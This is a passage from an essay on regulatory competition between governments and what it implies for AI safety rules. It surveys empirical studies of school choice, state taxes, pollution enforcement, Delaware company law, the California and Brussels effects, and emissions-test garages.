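Within one country, the game has up to four steps. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China. Lancieri and colleagues expect compliance when evasion would cost more than compliance, or when companies fear that the government will respond to evasion with harsher measures.

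The developer in the ten-state example could also evade the rule. If it expects to pay only 15 in fines, it will ignore the rule rather than spend 40 to comply or 25 to move. The state then keeps its developer and its strict rule, but gets no protection from the rule. Someone who counted only departures would conclude that competition had done no damage.

Companies may also capture a regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so held back enforcement of European data protection law. In the two-state version of the example, a government that counted all the harm to its residents would reject lax rules, because the harm of 40 exceeds the gain of 10. A captured government that gave the harm only a fifth of its proper weight would count it as 8 and choose lax rules.

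When many countries play the game at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes:

- Multiple local regimes: countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion. This can work if compliance is fairly cheap.
- International harmonization: differences become so costly that governments coordinate, often with companies' support. Merger control has moved some way in this direction.
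- Unilateral imposition: one large market sets a strict rule, and companies adopt it everywhere to avoid making several versions. Apple did this with USB-C chargers after the EU required them.
- Global fragmentation: countries insist on their own rules at any cost, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

A 2025 analysis expected governments to set their own policies on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on others. It was written after President Trump had rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures and while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its main concern was that companies might harmonize the rules themselves by persuading governments everywhere to leave them largely unregulated. Rules would then be uniform and weak, so similar rules across countries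 don't prove that a race to the bottom has been avoided.

Lancieri and colleagues call their model stylized. They assume that governments and companies weigh the costs and benefits of each step, but they don't estimate those costs for any AI law. Their historical examples, from fields such as privacy and cloud computing, show which moves are possible but not how often companies make them. Lancieri and colleagues also describe compliance with enforceable rules as the ideal case for a country, which assumes that the rules reduce harm.

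## Evidence from schools, local government and taxes

Economists have tested competition between governments most thoroughly on schools and taxes, because schools report test scores and tax rates are written into law. Most AI rules are only a few years old, so they don't have comparable records yet.

Even with good records, the effect of competition is hard to isolate. Suburbs with many school districts may have good test scores because the districts compete or because the parents are rich. Researchers therefore look for a change in competition, or in what people could gain by moving, that is unrelated to how good the provider already was.

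### Moving away from pollution

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested whether people move for better local conditions, as Tiebout's argument requires. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and counted the residents of each in 1990 and 2000. They identified circles near polluting plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of hazardous chemical emissions reported by plants. About 10 percent of the circles were near such a plant at the start. By 2000, 4 percent had lost all their exposure and 1 percent had become exposed for the first time.

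People might leave the area around a plant because local jobs are disappearing, rather than because of pollution. To rule this out, Banzhaf and Walsh compared circles within the same school district or zip code. Residents of neighboring circles can reach much the same jobs, so if the circles beside the plant lose people relative to the others, pollution is the likely reason.

Population growth was 10 to 16 percentage points lower in circles that were exposed at the start. Newly exposed circles lost 5 to 9 percent of their population relative to the others, and circles where exposure ended gained 5 to 7 percent.

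These averages give a nearly empty circle the same weight as a crowded one. If 20 people leave a circle of 100 and another 20 leave a circle of 2,000, the average loss per circle is 10.5 percent, but less than 2 percent of all residents have left. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted circles by population, the loss from exposure at the start fell to between 3 and 5 percent, the gain when exposure ended was about 3 percent, and the effect of new exposure was mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

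Average household income also grew by roughly $2,000 to $3,000 less in the circles that started out polluted, at least in the unweighted estimates. Better-off people apparently left or stayed away. This fits Hirschman's worry that the people best placed to complain are the ones who leave.

Other researchers have found less movement. Cameron and McConnaha saw little change in who lived near four hazardous waste sites after a federal clean-up. Banzhaf and Walsh suggest that such studies missed local moves because they used census tracts, some of which are very large. They also acknowledge that firms may open or close plants because they expect a neighborhood to change, which makes the results for new and ended exposure less certain than those for initial exposure.

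But the study provides little evidence about pressure on governments, because a family can move half a mile away from a plant and still pay taxes to the same city. Banzhaf and Walsh also didn't examine whether any government tightened its pollution rules to bring people back.

### What a tax increase does to employers

Companies have more reason than households to compare states. In *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity*, Giroud and Rauh (2019) followed US firms with at least 100 employees and sites in two or more states from 1977 to 2011. They relied on the fact that some firms, called C corporations, pay corporate income tax, while the profits of pass-through entities go straight to the owners, who pay personal income tax on them.

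Suppose a state raises its corporate tax just as its economy weakens. The weak economy will hurt both C corporations and pass-through firms, but only C corporations will pay the higher tax. If only they cut back, the tax is probably responsible. Giroud and Rauh found this pattern. When a state raised its corporate tax by one percentage point, the number of sites per C corporation fell by about 0.5 percent, and the number of employees at each remaining site fell by a similar amount. Pass-through firms didn't respond to the corporate tax at all, though they did respond to the personal income tax.

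Firms moved about half of the lost activity to other states where they already operated. The rest disappeared or went abroad. About half of the effect came in the year of the tax change, and all of it by the following year. Firms in industries that can easily relocate responded most.

States might also have changed their taxes because they expected a boom or a slump. Giroud and Rauh therefore looked separately at the 161 larger changes and picked out those that legislators had made to close an inherited deficit or pursue a long-term goal. The results were very similar.

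So firms do move in response to taxes, but not enough to stop a state from raising them. If a state raises its corporate tax from 6 to 7 percent and loses 1 percent of its business activity, and taxable profits fall in proportion, its revenue per $100 of original profit rises from $6.00 to $6.93. Even if the loss reaches 3 percent over the following decade, the state still collects $6.79. A state that wanted only revenue would raise the tax, though one that also cares about jobs might hesitate. The calculation leaves out the other taxes that the departing firms and their workers had paid.

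Firms responded most strongly where the tax depended on the location of their staff and property. A company that operates in several states has to divide its taxable profit among them using each state's own formula. Until 1992 California gave equal weight to a company's sales, payroll and property in the state. By 2013 it counted only sales. Under a sales formula, a company that moves its factory to Nevada but keeps its Californian customers and some presence in the state saves little or no California tax. A market-access rule for AI systems works the same way. Giroud and Rauh still found strong effects in some states that weighted sales heavily, where further rules tied the tax back to the place of production.

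### Streams and school districts

A state that loses employers may or may not respond by governing better. Researchers can use schools to test whether competition improves government, because school results can be measured. In much of the United States each school district is a separate local government, and some metropolitan areas have dozens of districts while others have only a few.

Hoxby (2000), in *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?*, compared these areas. Her measure of choice was 1 − Σ*s*², where *s* is each district's share of the area's students. An area with one district scores 0, one with four equal districts scores 0.75, and one with twenty equal districts scores 0.95.

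The number of districts in an area may itself depend on how good the schools are. If a well-run district absorbs its neighbors, for example, the area ends up with good schools and little choice, and simply comparing areas with many and few districts would hide any benefit from competition. Hoxby therefore used streams as what economists call an instrument, something that affects the number of districts but does not otherwise affect today's teaching. Before modern transport, streams made it harder to get to school, so areas with many streams tended to end up with more and smaller districts. Pupils now cross streams by bridge, so a difference in test scores between areas with many and few streams should reflect the number of districts.

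Hoxby concluded that areas with more choice had more productive schools and fewer children in private schools. Test scores were higher, and moving from no choice to maximum choice reduced spending per pupil by about 7 percent. The result became some of the most influential evidence for school choice.

When Jesse Rothstein tried to reproduce Hoxby's result, she gave him a corrected dataset, not the one behind her published figures. *Does Competition Among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (Rothstein 2005), a comment with the same title as Hoxby's paper, lists the errors he found in the corrected data. Several Ohio districts appeared in the Raleigh-Durham area of North Carolina, and more than a quarter of metropolitan districts had no area code. Hoxby's program also matched some students to schools at random, so its estimates changed with each run. Rothstein ran it 10,000 times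 and got gains in reading scores of between 2.2 and 8.2 points, with an average of 5.4.

The stream counts were a bigger problem. Hoxby had counted the larger streams by hand from printed maps, and her result depended on that count. She counted 5 larger streams for Fort Lauderdale. Rothstein counted 12 on the same kind of map, and his research assistant, working separately, counted 15. When he replaced her count with measures that anyone could compute from public data, the estimated benefit was generally less than half as large and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

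Adding private school students reduced the estimated effect further. Leaving them out can mislead, because if competition keeps some high-scoring children in public schools who would otherwise have gone private, average public school scores rise even if teaching doesn't improve. In Rothstein's preferred estimate, a typical difference in choice between areas (one standard deviation) raised scores by just under 0.05 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero.

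The *American Economic Review* published the comment in 2007 with a reply from Hoxby, who rejected every significant criticism. She argued that more than 90 percent of streams stay within a single metropolitan area, so it hardly matters whether one counts them by where they end or where they flow. She also said that when Rothstein added private school students, he used less accurate location data for all students, which would make any real effect look smaller.

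Rothstein himself wrote that the data couldn't rule out a large benefit from competition, because the United States has only a few hundred metropolitan areas to compare. But a result that depends on one person's count of streams is weak support for a general claim about competition. Later studies of school choice give better evidence.

### Public schools that can lose students

In 2012 the Los Angeles school district set up 16 "Zones of Choice". Families in a zone could apply to any of its high schools, while most other families in the district still had to use the school assigned to their address. Campos and Kearns (2023), in *The Impact of Public School Choice*, compared the two groups before and after the change, matching each school in a zone with one outside that had similar shares of poor and Hispanic students.

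Results in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2012, but afterwards the zones improved faster. By about the sixth year, their students' reading scores had risen by 0.16 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Enrolment in four-year colleges rose by about 5 percentage points, an increase of a quarter.

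The schools had reasons to compete. A school that lost students could also lose teachers, counselors or nurses. Between 65 and 70 percent of applicants ranked a school other than their local one first, and the share who enrolled in such a school rose from 7 percent to about 30 percent.

Campos and Kearns found that most of the students' gains came from schools improving, rather than from students finding schools that suited them better. The weakest schools improved most, and schools that faced more competition improved more.

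To measure competition, they calculated how much each student gained from having more schools to choose from:

OVG = (1/λ) × [ln Σ*e*^V (all schools now open) − ln Σ*e*^V (schools open before)]

OVG is option value gain. V is how attractive a school is to the student after allowing for distance, and λ is how much the student dislikes each extra mile of travel, so OVG is measured in miles.

Suppose a student could previously attend only the local school, with V = 1, or a charter school outside the system, with V = 0, and let λ = 0.5. A new option as attractive as the local school is worth about 1.1 miles of travel to the student, while an unattractive one, with V = −1, is worth only 0.2 miles. A principal whose students all have high gains from new options has the most to lose by not improving. By the same measure, a developer gains little from a second safety regime it would never want to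 use.

Campos and Kearns's study has several weak points. California changed its tests during the period, although that can't explain the rise in college enrolment. The study had no results for individual students at independent charter schools. Suspensions also rose in the zones, so part of the improvement may have come from stricter discipline.

Conditions in Los Angeles were unusually favorable, too. Each family had only a few schools to compare, and schools held information sessions for parents. Most families in a zone were similar in income and ethnicity, so parents had little reason to choose a school for its other pupils. In Chicago Booth's *Does Restricting Choice Lead to Better Schools?*, Campos says the effects could be weaker in New York, or in zones that mixed families by race or income, because parents there might pay less attention to school quality.

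In Florida the competition came from private schools. The state gives companies a tax credit for donating to a fund that pays private school fees for children from low-income families. In *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students* (2023), Figlio, Hart and Karbownik studied the children who stayed in public schools. The program exposed public schools to more competition if they already had many private schools nearby when it began. The researchers followed individual students over time, which controls for fixed differences between children, such as family background.

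As the program grew, students in the more exposed public schools gained more. Their test scores rose, and they were absent and suspended less often. Children from poorer families benefited most, but better-off children also gained. The design can't rule out that places with many private schools were also changing in other ways.

Figlio and Hart found in an earlier paper that scores in the exposed schools began to rise after the state announced the program but before any student had used a scholarship to leave, so a credible threat of losing students was apparently enough to raise scores.

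Choice doesn't always create such a threat. Hoxby (2003), in *School choice and school competition*, argues that competition works only if money follows students and schools can open, grow, shrink or close. Minnesota had what she calls "pseudo-choice". Students could transfer to another district but brought only part of their funding, so each new student cost the receiving district's taxpayers money and the district had little reason to attract them.

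Jabbar and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *The Competitive Effects of School Choice on Student Achievement* (2019) and found small positive effects on average, so the Los Angeles results are among the more encouraging. Together with the Florida results, they make a reasonable case that public providers improve when the people they serve can leave and take money with them.

### Does competition shrink government?

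Brennan and Buchanan predicted that governments that compete for taxpayers would stay smaller than a single central government. Wallace Oates tested this in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985) by checking whether more decentralized systems took a smaller share of national income, using data on 43 countries and on the American states. He measured centralization by the central government's share of public revenue and spending, and found no strong relationship between centralization and the total size of government.

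That might mean competition doesn't restrain governments, but Oates's comparison had the same weakness as a simple comparison of school districts. Voters who want a lot of public services may also prefer to have them run locally, so decentralized systems might be large for reasons unrelated to competition. A region also doesn't compete for taxpayers if the central government pays most of its bills.

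Jonathan Rodden took up the second point in *Reviving Leviathan* (2003). He compared countries over time and found that government tended to be smaller where local authorities raised their own taxes, and to grow faster where they relied on grants from the center. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's theory better, including their suspicion of central grants. But the study compares a modest number of countries that differ in many other ways.

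A fall in total spending isn't proof of less waste either, because the government may have cut useful services.

### Governments that react to one another

Besley and Case's 1995 study of American states from 1960 to 1988 tested whether voters compare their state's taxes with those of neighboring states. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose the next election, but the effect was smaller if neighboring states had also raised taxes. Voters seem to have blamed governors for increases confined to their own state but put wider increases down to bad luck.

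Neighboring states may also change their taxes together because a recession hits them all. To account for this, Besley and Case compared governors who could run again with those whom term limits barred from running. A recession affects both groups, but only the first has to worry about voters. Governors who could run again followed their neighbors' tax changes, and the others didn't. This is good evidence for yardstick competition, but it concerns a policy that voters can see on their own tax bills.

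Countries also respond to one another's tax rates, perhaps for a different reason. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano used data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries cut their corporate tax rates by an average of one percentage point, a typical country cut its own by about 0.7 points.

To separate competition from imitation, they looked at capital controls, which limit how much money people can move across borders. A government that fears losing investment has to react to other countries' tax rates only if the investment can leave, whereas one that merely copies fashionable policies would do so with or without controls. The researchers found that countries reacted to one another only when both were open to capital. Average tax rates in rich countries fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent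 by 2001, and the researchers attributed most of that fall to the lifting of controls.

Later work has made economists more cautious about measuring such reactions. In *Tax Competition among Local Governments* (2012), Teemu Lyytikäinen studied a Finnish reform that raised minimum property tax rates and so forced some municipalities to raise their taxes. Their neighbors had no such obligation, so any change in the neighbors' taxes would have been a reaction. He found no sign of one, although the usual statistical method suggested a strong reaction among the same municipalities. Finnish property taxes differ from national corporate taxes, partly because houses can't move abroad, but the result suggests that some earlier studies mistook shared circumstances for competition.

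### Which AI choices resemble these

In the school studies, the family that chooses also lives with the result and can see it within a few years. Only some choices about AI systems share these features.

| Choice | Who bears a bad result | When the chooser finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A family picks a high school | Its own child | Within about four years |
| A family moves away from a polluting plant | The family | At once for smells, perhaps decades later for illness |
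| A software company picks an AI coding tool | Mostly the company and its customers | Within weeks, when programs fail |
| A hospital picks an AI system to read scans | Patients, and the hospital if they sue | Within months or years, if it checks against later diagnoses |
| A developer picks a state with fewer safety tests | Often people outside the company | At once for the savings, perhaps never for the added risk |

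The software company is in much the same position as a parent in Los Angeles. It uses its coding tool every day, notices when the tool fails and can switch to another. Competition should therefore make coding tools more reliable in ways that customers notice.

The hospital is a harder case because patients bear most of the harm, and a missed tumor may not come to light for a year or more. The hospital would also need a fair way to compare systems. In Los Angeles, every student took the same state exam, which the schools didn't write or mark. If each AI developer designs its own tests and publishes its own results, buyers have no common, independent test for comparing systems.

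The tax studies are the closest comparison to a developer's choice of state, but they measured only whether firms leave and whether governments cut their rates, not whether anyone was better protected. If complying with a safety rule costs about as much as a one-point rise in corporate tax, Giroud and Rauh's estimates suggest that a state would lose only a small part of its AI industry in the short run. A state could still lose a lot at once if a large data center or laboratory left, and states also compete for these with tax breaks. If Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano are right, countries cut corporate taxes before many firms had left, and governments may relax safety rules in the same way.

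Timing is another difference. The gains in Los Angeles took about six years to reach their full size, and the schools were still teaching much the same subjects by then. AI developers replace their models far more often, so a state that waited six years to compare its safety rules with a neighbor's would be learning about systems that most people had stopped using.

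## Evidence from environmental, labour and company law

Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed research on regulatory races between governments in labor, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, where banks can sometimes choose their own supervisor. They concluded that the two conditions for a race are rarely met: firms must move because of regulation, and governments must set their rules with those moves in mind.

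Researchers more often found sorting, in which politics within each state led it to keep its own rules, much as Tiebout's towns offer different services. Where rules became more alike, governments had usually agreed on a common standard or copied one another.

The survey grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference, which Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*. Congressman Barney Frank said that businesses fought proposed rules effectively by claiming that the cost would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether he and his colleagues had any way to assess those claims, and he replied that they needed scholars' help to do so. A government that can't assess such a claim may weaken a rule to prevent a move that the firm would never have made.

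Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, reviewed the international evidence and found few prolonged races, even in the European single market, where mutual recognition should encourage them. He reported that regulation was seldom a major factor in where firms located, compared with labour costs, access to markets and existing industry.

Other studies find that firms do respond to regulation. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared US counties that met federal air quality standards with counties that failed them and so faced stricter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to cleaner counties, so the national loss was smaller. Firms therefore move more than Radaelli's review suggests, but that doesn't show that governments change their rules in response.

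### Labor laws

In a study that Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed, Thomas Holmes (1998) compared manufacturing on either side of state borders. Land, climate and transport are usually similar a few miles apart, so a sudden jump at the border points to state policy. Manufacturing's share of employment was about a third higher on the side with a right-to-work law, which bars contracts that require workers to pay a union. But states with these laws tended to favor business in other ways too, and Holmes used the law only as a marker for a state's pro-business policies as a whole.

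The history of child labor shows that competition between states can do damage even when no state lowers its standards. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes how the industrial states of the North passed some limits early in the twentieth century but hesitated to go further because factories might move south, where child labor was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. A researcher looking for states that weakened their laws would have found little, because the damage came from competition discouraging states from passing stricter ones.

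It is less clear how much those missing laws would have achieved. Carolyn Moehling (1999) found that state age limits explained little of the fall in child labor around 1900.

### How states enforce pollution laws

Environmental law offers the most direct tests of whether governments react to one another. Congress sets national standards for many kinds of pollution. States generally can't weaken these standards, but they do much of the inspecting and fining, so a state that wants to attract a factory can send fewer inspectors.

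Researchers therefore compare each state's enforcement with enforcement in the states it competes with for investment. The direction of the response matters, because states might follow one another for reasons unrelated to competition.

| Competitors' enforcement | Race to the bottom | Race to the top | Following in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer than the state's own | State loosens | No response | State loosens |
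| Stricter than the state's own | No response | State tightens | State tightens |

Suppose a state carries out 100 inspections a year and its competitors carry out 80. If the competitors cut back to 60 and the state then drops to 90, that fits a race to the bottom. But if the state would also have increased its inspections had its competitors gone from 120 to 140, it may just be copying common practice.

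Early results were mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) measured the strictness of states' environmental rules by what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. They found that states responded to competing states that had started out stricter but not to those that had started out laxer, which looks more like a race to the top. States responded to immediate neighbors within two years and to more distant states within five.

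Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to their competitors, but they followed increases in enforcement as well as decreases.

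An average over all states could hide a race among the most vulnerable ones. Konisky (2007) tested this in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*. He expected more downward pressure on states with small or slow-growing economies, and on those that depended on mobile or heavily polluting industries. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several of his tests, the only states that reacted to competitors were those he had expected to be least vulnerable.

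More recent work has revived the case for a race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, studied the enforcement of surface-mining and air pollution rules over 35 years and found the one-sided response that Konisky had not found in 2007. The longer period or the different set of laws might explain the new result. In surface mining, the race was stronger under Republican presidents. States may expect less federal supervision under them, but other differences between presidencies could also explain the pattern.

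On balance, these studies show that states pay attention to their competitors' enforcement, and the longest of them suggests that this weakens enforcement. They don't measure how much more pollution people breathed as a result. A state may also inspect less because its firms have become more careful, so reduced enforcement doesn't always leave people less protected.

### When Washington stepped back

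In the early 1980s the Reagan administration gave the states some environmental authority, mostly through grant cuts and administrative reforms. If federal supervision had been preventing a race to the bottom, standards should then have started to fall.

Arik Levinson (2003) found no convincing evidence that states began to compete harder after Reagan took office, whether on the pollution costs they imposed on manufacturers or on hazardous waste taxes. John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) found that environmental quality didn't generally decline under Reagan's new policy. Daniel Millimet (2003) found signs of a race to the top, with spending on pollution control rising by the mid-1980s.

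These results are reassuring about looser supervision. But Congress had kept the national standards, so nobody learned what states would have done without them.

### The dispute over Delaware

Company law is a favorable setting for regulatory competition because companies can easily switch jurisdictions. An American company can move its legal home to another state with shareholder approval and some paperwork, without moving its offices or staff.

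Fox, in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, explains why antitrust law differs from company law. A company's internal affairs follow the law of the one state that charters it. But a cartel can break the antitrust law of every country whose markets it affects, so its members gain little by moving. Fox found only a modest race to the bottom among antitrust laws, along with a race to the top.

Delaware, with about a million residents, is the legal home of more than half of America's publicly traded companies. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had won this position by favoring managers over shareholders. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, and the state earns much of its revenue from company fees. Cary called the result a "race for the bottom" and wanted a federal minimum standard.

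Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that if a state let managers cheat shareholders, companies incorporated there would have trouble raising money and their share prices would fall. Another firm could then buy such a company cheaply and replace its managers. On this view, managers choose laws that are good for shareholders in order to keep their jobs.

As Swire points out, Cary and Winter agreed that competition had made company law less strict. They disagreed about whether shareholders were worse off.

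Several researchers have looked for the answer in share prices:

- Roberta Romano (1985) found that prices tended to rise when companies announced a move to a new legal home. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on company fees made it a reliable choice, since it had so much to lose by neglecting its customers.
- Robert Daines (2001) compared companies by Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids.
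- Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that only small Delaware companies were worth more, by 2 to 3 percent, and that even this advantage disappeared after 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, showed no benefit in any year from 1991 to 2002.

None of this supports Cary's fear that Delaware law seriously harms shareholders, but the evidence that it helps them is fragile. Better-run companies might also be more likely to incorporate in Delaware, which would make its law look better than it is.

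Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar (2002) argued that states other than Delaware made little effort to attract public companies. Most would have earned very little from extra incorporations under their existing taxes, and none had built a serious rival to Delaware's specialized business court. If Kahan and Kamar were right, companies could move but most governments weren't trying to attract them, so one of the two conditions for a race was missing.

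Lamoreaux also considers the most cited historical case, New Jersey's drive to attract companies from 1889 onward, overstated. She found that states differed widely in how hard they pursued antitrust cases in this period. Western states, where farmers and other opponents of big business were stronger, were generally more active than eastern ones. This fits the survey's conclusion that politics at home often matters more than competition.

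Competition over company law has since intensified. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. That June the company's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas, which was setting up its own business court. Other companies left Delaware or considered leaving. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder and narrowed their right to inspect company records.

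In this case companies left and the state changed its law, so both conditions for a race appear to have held. The change favoured the people with the most influence over where a company incorporates, as Cary would have predicted. Supporters said that the old law had become unpredictable and that clearer rules would benefit investors, which is closer to Winter's argument.

Even if Winter were clearly right about company law, that wouldn't settle the question for AI safety, because his argument relies on shareholders being able to sell their shares. A pedestrian whom a test car might hit has no equivalent option.

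### Strict rules that spread

The political scientist David Vogel (1995) argued that trade can also push standards up. He called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed California to set stricter limits than the national ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and let California go further. In 1994 twelve eastern states announced that they would adopt the new California limits too.

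Swire identifies three mechanisms in Vogel's account. Firms that already meet the strict standard to export have less reason to oppose it at home, as in Smuha's example of countries A and B. Local producers may favor a strict rule because they can meet it more easily than foreign competitors can. Once some firms comply at a reasonable cost, others can no longer claim that the standard is impossible to meet.

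The last of these doesn't require anyone to relocate. If one developer shows that it can run a demanding safety test without delaying its releases much, legislators elsewhere can cite that as good evidence against companies that call the test unworkable.

Radaelli judged that the evidence supported Vogel's prediction better than it supported the idea of a race to the bottom. He cited John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos's study of thirteen areas of global business regulation, which found that standards had risen in areas including health and safety, the environment and the supervision of banks' financial soundness. German and US companies also often applied their home environmental standards in developing countries, partly because running all their plants the same way was more efficient. But Radaelli warned against treating this as a general law, because Vogel's effect depends on particular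 conditions.

Anu Bradford (2012) set out such conditions for the European Union, whose rules many companies follow worldwide. She called this the Brussels effect and argued that it requires:

1. A large market that companies don't want to abandon.
2. Regulators with the expertise and authority to enforce the rules.
3. A political preference for strict rules.
4. A target that can't easily move away. Consumers usually stay where they are, but capital can leave.
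5. A product or business practice that is hard to split, so that it costs more to keep a separate version for each market than to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

An AI developer might satisfy the last condition for one rule but not for another. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, but showing European users a different warning would be cheap. A rule about training is therefore more likely than a rule about warnings to affect the developer's products elsewhere.

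Swire thought the California effect covered only a small part of environmental law. California can refuse to admit cars that pollute, but it can't easily refuse a clean car because the factory that made it pollutes Nevada. It would have to monitor pollution in another state, and the courts would probably treat a ban or tariff as discrimination against out-of-state goods. The effect is also weak if people can buy or use the product elsewhere. If California had required oil tankers to have double hulls, shippers might have delivered the oil through another state.

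Many AI safety measures concern how a developer works, such as how it protects a model from theft during training. The EU's AI Act makes some of these measures mandatory for companies that place powerful models on the European market. It can't give the EU the same power over a foreign company that never sells there.

Rules can also be too strict. Local producers may use strict rules to keep out foreign competitors, leaving customers with higher prices. A town may refuse a waste site that would benefit the whole region because its own residents would have to live with the smell, and if every town does the same, the region has nowhere to put its waste. Swire describes such refusals as the race to the bottom in reverse.

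### Races to the middle

Governments can also compete by adopting common rules. Magnuson (2020) argues in *The Race to the Middle* that US states often gain by adopting rules that many other states already have. A state can see how an established rule has worked elsewhere, and companies prefer rules they already know. Compatible rules are more useful to everyone who deals with several states. A state whose rules resemble those of other states is also less likely to provoke Congress into intervening.

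Suppose five states require AI developers to report accidents on the same form, and a sixth is considering its own form, which would collect better information. Developers already have software and staff for the common form and would object to a second one, so the sixth state might well copy the others even if no developer moves or threatens to move.

Magnuson welcomes some of this, because it restrains races in either direction and reduces conflict between state laws. But he worries that a mediocre rule could crowd out a better one merely because more states have it. States would try fewer new ideas, which weakens the argument that rival regimes help governments discover good rules. Moving to another state would also achieve less, since a developer or resident would find much the same law there.

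His argument fits Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that similar rules result more often from imitation than from a race. But imitation makes causes hard to identify, because several states that adopt the same weak rule may be competing for developers or just copying the first state's text.

### What the federal minimums may hide

Most American studies of pollution rules cover years when federal minimum standards were already in force. If researchers find no race to the bottom in those years, the federal minimums may be the reason.

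Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, notes that fear of such a race was a powerful argument for national environmental laws in the early 1970s. Swire wrote when Republicans in Congress were proposing to repeal some of them, and he predicted serious failures if the federal minimums went. He gave three reasons:

- Some pollution crosses state lines, and some harms people who aren't born yet.
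- Officials can't accurately measure what a cleaner environment is worth to residents. A company negotiating with a state has a much better idea of what it stands to gain.
- A few firms bear the immediate costs of a rule and organize against it, while the benefits are spread among many people who may never know that the rule protected them.

Swire added that officials might relax a rule because they wrongly believed other states were about to undercut them, or might use that belief as an excuse to favor industry. Frank's account of companies threatening to leave suggests how officials could come to believe this.

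Even the California effect relied on federal law. The eastern states that followed California on car exhaust acted through a commission that the Clean Air Act created, and they had to meet federal air quality requirements. Several later opposed including the stricter limits in their own plans. Swire doubted that they would have followed California without federal pressure.

The environmental record from before 1970 is disputed. Swire notes that people widely believed the states had failed badly, but Indur Goklany (1999) found that air quality in many American cities was already improving before the federal government took control, as local governments acted against smoke and households switched to cleaner fuels. Smoke is easy to see and mostly harms people nearby, so this improvement is weaker evidence about dangers that are invisible or cross borders.

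Although no comprehensive federal standard governs a company's internal affairs, federal securities law protects investors in every state, and Congress can always add to it. Company law therefore does not test how states compete without a federal minimum. Delaware's restraint may partly reflect the threat of federal intervention, as Magnuson's argument would suggest.

Some states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies from limiting pollution more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. Some of these states may have thought the federal standard was about right, while others may have wanted a much weaker one, but their pollution limits look the same as long as the federal minimum applies.

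## Evidence from firms that choose their own inspector

A minimum standard protects people only if someone checks that firms meet it, and in many industries each firm hires its own inspector. Changing inspectors is the easiest form of exit, so competition should have a strong effect here. Choosing an inspector is also the closest parallel to a developer choosing among AI safety regimes, because the firm makes the choice and other people often bear the risk.

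An inspector who fails a client may lose that client to a rival. One who wrongly passes a client may lose its license if somebody finds out. Leniency therefore pays when

*pV* > *qL*

where *p* is the chance that a failed client leaves, *V* is what the client's future business is worth, *q* is the chance that somebody catches a false pass, and *L* is what the license is worth.

Suppose a client is worth 5,000 to an inspector, the inspector's license is worth 100,000, and a false pass carries a 1 percent chance of getting caught and losing the license. The expected cost of a false pass is then 1,000. With few rivals, the chance of losing a failed client might be 10 percent, so honesty has an expected cost of 500 and the inspector stays honest. If more rivals raise that chance to 60 percent, the cost of honesty rises to 3,000 and the inspector has reason to cheat. Raising the chance of getting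 caught to 5 percent would increase the expected cost of a false pass to 5,000, which would give the inspector reason to stay honest even with many rivals.

### Car emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which corresponds to a higher *p*. New garages seem to have been lenient to win their first customers.

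Californian drivers behave similarly. Thomas Hubbard (2002) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that they were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Competition did discipline the garages, in that they gave drivers what they wanted. But a driver whose dirty car passes saves the cost of a repair, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Bennett and his colleagues think the problem is worse where the state restricts prices, because garages that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency.

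### The same bank under two supervisors

American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing between a national and a state charter. Simply comparing the ratings different supervisors give them would be misleading, because risky banks may prefer one type of charter.

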